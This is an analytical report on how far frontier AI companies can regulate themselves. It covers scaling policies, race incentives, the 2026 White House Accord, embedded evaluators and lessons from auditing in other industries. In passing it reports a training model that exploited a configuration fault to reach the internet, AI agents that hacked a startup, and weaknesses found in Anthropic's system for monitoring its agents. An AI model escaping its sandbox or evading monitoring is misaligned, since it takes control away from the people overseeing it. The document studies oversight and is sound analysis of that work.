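A model crosses Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education obtain and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections for such a model, called ASL-3, which includes filters on inputs and outputs, bug bounties and measures against theft of the model. It publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the protections are adequate. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term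 Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, only if their decision relies heavily on the argument that rival models already impose much of the risk.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

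Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic promises to match them. Neither promise applies if several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless, which seems at least as likely. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but any company can do that without a policy.

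Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

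Anthropic also argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the careful one will lose its influence. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

These are reasonable grounds for not making a promise that one company can't keep, but weaker grounds for dropping the parts it could keep. Ambiguous test results are also a reason for caution, and Anthropic had earlier responded to them by adding safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", because readers had taken the old text literally.

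Anthropic had made a smaller change of this kind before. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 protections, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those protections had to stop. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of such revisions, and its stated reason for this one was that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from jailbreaks. Outsiders can see what changed, but they had no way to stop it.

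### What companies do better than outsiders

Companies know their own models best. Their staff can inspect a model's training data, internal activity and written reasoning, and can retrain it when they find a fault. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, regulators may lack this knowledge, and a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete.

Companies can also act fast. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. An outside authority could not act until it knew about the problem, and in a fast-moving incident the company usually knows first.

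Frameworks have also had useful effects. Anthropic says it developed its input and output filters to meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the filters exist, and people who attacked them found them hard to get past. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something like them. A company that has a reason to do so can try out a rule that legislators later adopt.

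### Two companies in a race

Competition can remove that reason. Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop AI carefully or carelessly. The table shows one company's payoffs in arbitrary units, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Company is careless | 4 | 2 |

A careless company gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, because it reaches the market first, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is careless, because it keeps up. Carelessness is therefore better by 1 whatever the rival does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies choose carelessness and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had been careful.

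The result changes if carelessness costs the company an amount c. A careless company then gets 4 − c or 2 − c, so care is the better choice in both columns once c is greater than 1. If a careless company has only a 10% chance of paying, the bill must exceed 10 to have the same effect. The company itself has to bear the cost, so harm to strangers doesn't affect its choice unless someone makes it pay for that harm.

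*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies' payoffs from investing in safety can change. Customers may avoid an unsafe product, courts may hold its maker liable, and companies that trust each other may find it easier to cooperate.

Trust alone does nothing in the original game, because a company that is sure its rival will be careful still gains by being careless. Trust can matter a great deal once customers respond to carelessness. Suppose customers punish a careless company only if they have a careful one to switch to, and that this lowers the careless company's payoff by 1.5. The 4 in the table becomes 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same. A company now does best by being careful if its rival is careful (3 against 2.5), but still does best by being careless if its rival is careless (2 against 1).

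If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful yields an average of 3p + (1 − p) and being careless yields 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Being careful is better when p is above two-thirds. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful can end up careless because each is only 60% sure that the other will be careful. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that they are being careful follows the same logic and has the same weakness, since Anthropic may never get that evidence.

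Companies also compete more than once, so each can punish the other for cheating. In the original game, if both companies have been careful, one that turns careless gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, because both are careless from then on. If each round counts w times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to w/(1 − w). That is more than 1 when w is above one half, so staying careful is then worthwhile. But a company that expects the next model or two to decide the race will give later rounds little weight, and the threat of punishment can't work at all if the companies can't see each other cheat.

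Real companies choose among many degrees of care and have more than one rival, and nobody knows their true payoffs. Still, OpenAI seems to feel the pressure the game describes. In April 2025 it wrote into its framework that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. With Anthropic's rewrite, both companies' policies depended partly on what their rivals did.

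### Whether companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as security testing and research on risks. Sixteen companies eventually signed up. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model parameters from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

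A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never discussed would also score zero. The study measures how far outsiders could confirm that a company kept its word, rather than whether it did. For a voluntary promise, the difference may not matter much, because the main penalty is public embarrassment, which depends on what outsiders can see.

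At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Many published a framework, but xAI had only a draft by the deadline, promised to finish it within three months, and missed that date too. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely details of its safety testing. Google disputed the accusation.

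The frameworks themselves were thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not specified the level of capability at which they would stop development, even though this was an important part of the Seoul promise. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is also hard to reconcile with that promise. Companies mostly did publish frameworks, which is fairly cheap and easy to check, but they did much less about the parts that would require money or time.

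The pauses of 2026 are better evidence in the companies' favour. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. Anthropic reported the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

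On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration fault to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases.

Delays like these are expensive, so they are stronger evidence than a framework that a company will restrain itself. However, OpenAI paused training after an alarming test or an incident, and the company itself decided when each pause could end. The pauses were also short. Earlier in the year, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and a company with that sort of lead can pause for two weeks and stay ahead. The pauses don't show that a company would stop for long enough to fall behind, which is the situation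 the race game describes.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the chance that a model will hack into other systems.
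2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The Accord isn't legally binding, as the National Law Review explains, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no government agency supervises compliance. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The companies don't have to publish the audit results. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

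The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for this approach because companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Audits may find faults in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed. If something does go wrong, they may help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also argues that the Accord is partly enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking a public promise.

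That last argument depends on how firmly the companies promised. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the American committee that reviews foreign investments examines the pact's wording. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The official, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies, notes that nobody can prove such a sentence false. The companies used "will" only to promise regular meetings to set standards. A regulator would probably have an easier case against a company that broke a specific promise in its own safety framework.

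Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticizes the Accord in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Wheeler (2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* had earlier called for an enforceable agreement on uniform standards, arguing that without one some companies will cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

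Cato accepts part of this criticism. A new company that never signed the Accord could ignore it, and nobody has defined what makes a control "robust". But Cato also worries that officials could, with little justification, punish companies they dislike, because the Accord puts no limits on the government's role. Clear legal rules would address both problems by binding companies that did not sign and limiting what officials could do to those that did.

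The four layers are still a sensible design. They resemble controls banks already use, and they separate the people who build a safeguard from those who check it. But in the race game, the Accord barely changes the payoffs. A careless company risks some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but it keeps the advantage of being first.

### Pacing and a common standards body

On 12 September, two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious proposal in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should slow the development of new models until safeguards could catch up. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the most effective way to do this was to regulate all American frontier companies, with outside audits and permanent embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed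 his company to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right."

Embedded evaluators made more progress than pacing did. By mid-September OpenAI was backing a bill in the House of Representatives that would require such evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The Accord does not mention pacing. OpenAI wrote in November that it was "pacing the development and release" of its models, but it was describing its own decisions, not an agreement with its rivals. Competition law generally forbids rivals to limit their output together, which would make such an agreement legally awkward and is a good reason for a government to be involved.

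In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to test frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel those that break them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. By September, Rubio-Licht reports, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. Musk suggested that companies, including several Chinese ones, should test each other's models.

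An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues for the FINRA model because no company is put at a disadvantage by being careful if all of them have to follow the same rules. The industry also supplies the expertise, which a new government agency would struggle to hire. The model depends on compulsory membership and a supervisor that can overrule the industry, and neither was in place in late 2026. The Accord commits its signatories to meet and set standards, but it doesn't create a body that can test a model or stop its release. In November, OpenAI said that its own Safety Advisory Group and board committee review and oversee its decisions.

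### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later set up a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Members did not cut their emissions faster than other companies, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join.

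King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions. A company could join, benefit from the better reputation and change very little, because nobody outside the industry checked and the association did not punish members that fell short. King and Lenox needed to compare members with non-members because emissions were falling across the industry, and figures for members alone would have made the programme look successful. For the same reason, an AI company's report that its models have become safer since it adopted a framework does not show that the framework made them safer.

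Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that it reduced accidents at members' plants. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, while pollution mainly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies would probably regulate themselves fairly well against faults that drive away customers, such as agents that delete files, and less well against faults that harm strangers, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon.

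The favourable example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how it works. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and reveals the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. Plants became much more reliable over the following years, but the government tightened its rules in the same period, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO.

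| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | An internal team and an auditor the company chooses |
| Penalty for poor results | Very little | Shame among peers, higher insurance costs, possible action by the regulator | None in the Accord |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, since most operators were regional monopolies | Very strong |
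| Effect of one member's disaster on the rest | Some damage to reputation | Could close the whole industry, and members share the insurance costs | Uncertain |

Nuclear operators faced little competition, so they could easily share information about their mistakes. AI companies have secrets to protect and would be reluctant to let a rival's inspector in. Nuclear companies also had a stronger reason to care about the safety of one another's plants, because another accident like Three Mile Island could have turned the public against all of them. A disaster at one AI company might turn the public against its competitors too, or it might lead that company's customers to switch to them.

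INPO also had a regulator's backing, and it sometimes failed on its own. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner had to satisfy the regulator before it could reopen the plant. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

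## How far can private watchdogs be relied on?

Every American nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and lets its inspectors in. The private watchdogs that examine AI companies don't have this industry-wide membership and access, so what they learn depends largely on what each company agrees to show them.

### Who watches, and who pays

Evaluators with inside access see the most. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for inspecting AI systems. A company may show these evaluators unreleased models, training data and internal reports, and let them question its staff. They can usually publish their conclusions, though the company can black out some of the evidence.

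METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to Scripps News. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The access probably gives companies more influence than the tokens do, because METR could replace a donor, but only Anthropic can let it study Anthropic's unreleased models.

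Commercial auditors work for a fee, see only what their contract covers and often need the client's consent to publish. They include Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra on real software, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which is to test Anthropic's models and check whether they behave as intended. Such firms can hire more easily than charities as demand grows, but they also depend on keeping their clients.

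Watchdogs can grade companies from documents without anyone's permission. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a donor-funded group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades each company. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade among eight companies was a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable systems.

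FLI also sends companies a questionnaire. In the replies FLI published with its July 2025 edition, OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among the outsiders who had tested its models (Future of Life Institute, 2025). FLI can publish and criticise such answers, but it can't check them against internal records.

Watchdogs can still expose vague disclosures by reading them closely. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index compiled by Stanford University researchers, notes that Anthropic mentioned using data from users who had opted in but didn't make clear which products this covered. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the questions. As with the scores for the White House commitments, a low score may reflect secrecy rather than bad practice, and a company can raise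 its score by writing better documents.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders study the material and report their conclusions. It wants these outsiders to be experts who own no shares in the company they evaluate.

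Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still demand redactions. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

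OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI performs after the main training. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns.

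Apollo's task is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Anthropic compares the arrangement to permanent examiners in banks | Four months |
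| Access | About the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, saved versions from partway through training, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers |
| Redaction | Only narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
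| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, and no document records this, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working on site at OpenAI.

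Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI didn't mention that pledge and presented the terms as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments, which are much weaker. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and plans more embedded work later, so the gap may narrow.

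Other critics object to the small size of the teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have them than not. His objection is strongest against a general audit, because six people can thoroughly examine one training run or one claim but can't vouch for material they had no time to review.

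The companies also choose who examines them. Reuters reported in October that, during negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

Their concern about secrets has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would be a tempting target, so it needs good security. Testers can also create hazards. ITPro has named Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

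### The October dismissals

Evaluators learn much from employees, who know which questions to ask and where the records are. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, shortly before its agreements with outside evaluators were ready. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

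Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni similarly said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

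OpenAI first announced on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and the company replied that a thorough investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In the reply, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agrees with the researchers that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor frontier models.

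OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed the three employees for leaking secrets or used a confidentiality rule as a pretext. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. They also feared that colleagues would become more cautious, which is harder to test. An employee who reads that three people lost their jobs after working with evaluators may say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is true. OpenAI could reduce this problem by specifying in writing what staff may tell evaluators.

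### What eleven weeks inside Anthropic revealed

The most informative report to come from inside access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear before safeguards are ready.

METR began this work before the October agreement and under stricter terms, which let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

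METR's main measure was a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

The data included unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included, and public documents alone could not have shown this.

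METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have reached only 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR also acknowledged that its main figure was uncertain, and said it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The scores also come from well-specified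 tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, had already cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. If the staff were 12 times as productive while their models improved only twice as fast, most of the extra work was not turning into better models. It seems more likely that they overestimated their productivity, at least in part.

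Inside access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording is literally correct for 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

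The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses faster AI research as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic and METR looked at the same private evidence and disagreed about whether one of the company's promises now applied.

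Readers can't decide between them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would hurt the company commercially and show its rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement.

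McCandlish's argument is a good one for some of the redactions, since a safety review that made public how to speed up AI would have defeated its purpose. But Anthropic alone decided which evidence the argument covered, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The October agreement should help by limiting redactions to narrow categories, though it may not help much with training methods if they fit one of those categories.

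Before the report appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued for publishing evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could find true or false. An accountant's one-page opinion is useful because accounting has rules that limit how far two accountants can differ. METR's alternative estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9, show how much still depends on judgement. Unless the evidence is public, other researchers can't contest that judgement and the public has to trust METR.

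METR's record gives some grounds for that trust. METR (2026) published a review in May finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic kept inviting METR back after both findings. But nobody yet knows what a company would do after a finding that threatened a major release.

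### Auditors chosen by polluters

The best evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when the plants no longer choose or pay their auditors.

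They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly picked about half for a new system. In the other half, each plant went on hiring its own auditor. The new system had these rules:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random 20% of the measured sites soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
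4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so a lack of skill can't explain the false readings.

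The plants with honest auditors also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had reason to, because the regulator could use a truthful report to fine or close a plant.

A simple calculation shows why the rules support one another. Suppose a false report is worth b to the auditor, mainly because a satisfied client will hire it again. If the chance of a repeat measurement is q and exposure costs the auditor L, lying pays when

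b > q × L

If the chance of exposure (q) is 20%, the loss from exposure (L) must be more than five times the gain from lying (b) to deter an auditor from lying. Random assignment reduces b, because auditors can no longer win the next contract by pleasing the plant. Repeat measurements raise q, and paying auditors for accuracy raises L. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so their experiment can't show how much each achieved alone.

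Central payment would be easy to copy in AI. Companies could pay into a common fund according to their size, and an independent board could spend it. This would matter most for commercial auditors. METR already takes no fee, so its b is mostly future access. A fund would not change that, but a right of entry that companies can't withdraw would.

Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, but only a few organisations can now evaluate a frontier model, and they have different specialities. Apollo's deception specialists, for example, would be poorly used on a question about viruses. Repeat measurements are more promising. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, or reanalyse the same internal data, without being told the original result. But AI evaluations lack the legal limit and agreed method of measurement that exist for soot. If two evaluators got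 1.1 and 2.9 from the same data, both might be honest, and punishing the one who differed from the checker would teach evaluators to agree with one another.

### The example of credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, are a warning about what happens when an industry of private assessors develops without such rules. Until around 1970 the large American agencies charged investors, who wanted accurate grades, but then they began to charge the borrowers.

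*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two rating agencies that began charging borrowers instead of investors at different times. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged borrowers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower grades. After Standard & Poor's also began charging borrowers in 1974, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. Its grades rose mainly for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those expected to bring in higher fees.

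Decades later the agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of securities built from American home loans. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Bad models of the housing market contributed as well as bad incentives, so changing who paid the agencies might not have prevented all the bad ratings. Issuers could also approach several agencies and use the one with the best offer. In 2010 the American Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. Congress reduced the proposal to a study, and regulators never adopted it.

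AI evaluators have an advantage over rating agencies because those with the deepest access mostly don't depend on fees from the companies they judge. That could change if regulators or insurers start to require audits, because demand would outgrow what donors can support and companies would look for quick, cheap and friendly auditors. Ratings also became dangerous partly because the law required banks and pension funds to rely on them. Companies would similarly want an AI audit that gave them legal protection, whether or not it was any good.

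### Markets for regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that private regulators compete to meet goals set by the state. A government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete on quality and price. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short.

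Private regulation is appealing because legislators don't have to understand neural networks in detail. A private regulator can pay engineers more than a ministry can, and can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. Companies might also prefer private inspectors if they are more competent and faster than government ones.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, as borrowers did with rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by punishing regulators that let standards slip, but it can do so only if it can see the outcomes. A regulator's failures would soon show up in the figures for common harms such as fraud, but might not for rare catastrophes. Even if a regulator's clients went ten years without a disaster, the chance of one each year could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For these risks, the government would have to judge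 the regulator's methods rather than its results, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare it from needing.

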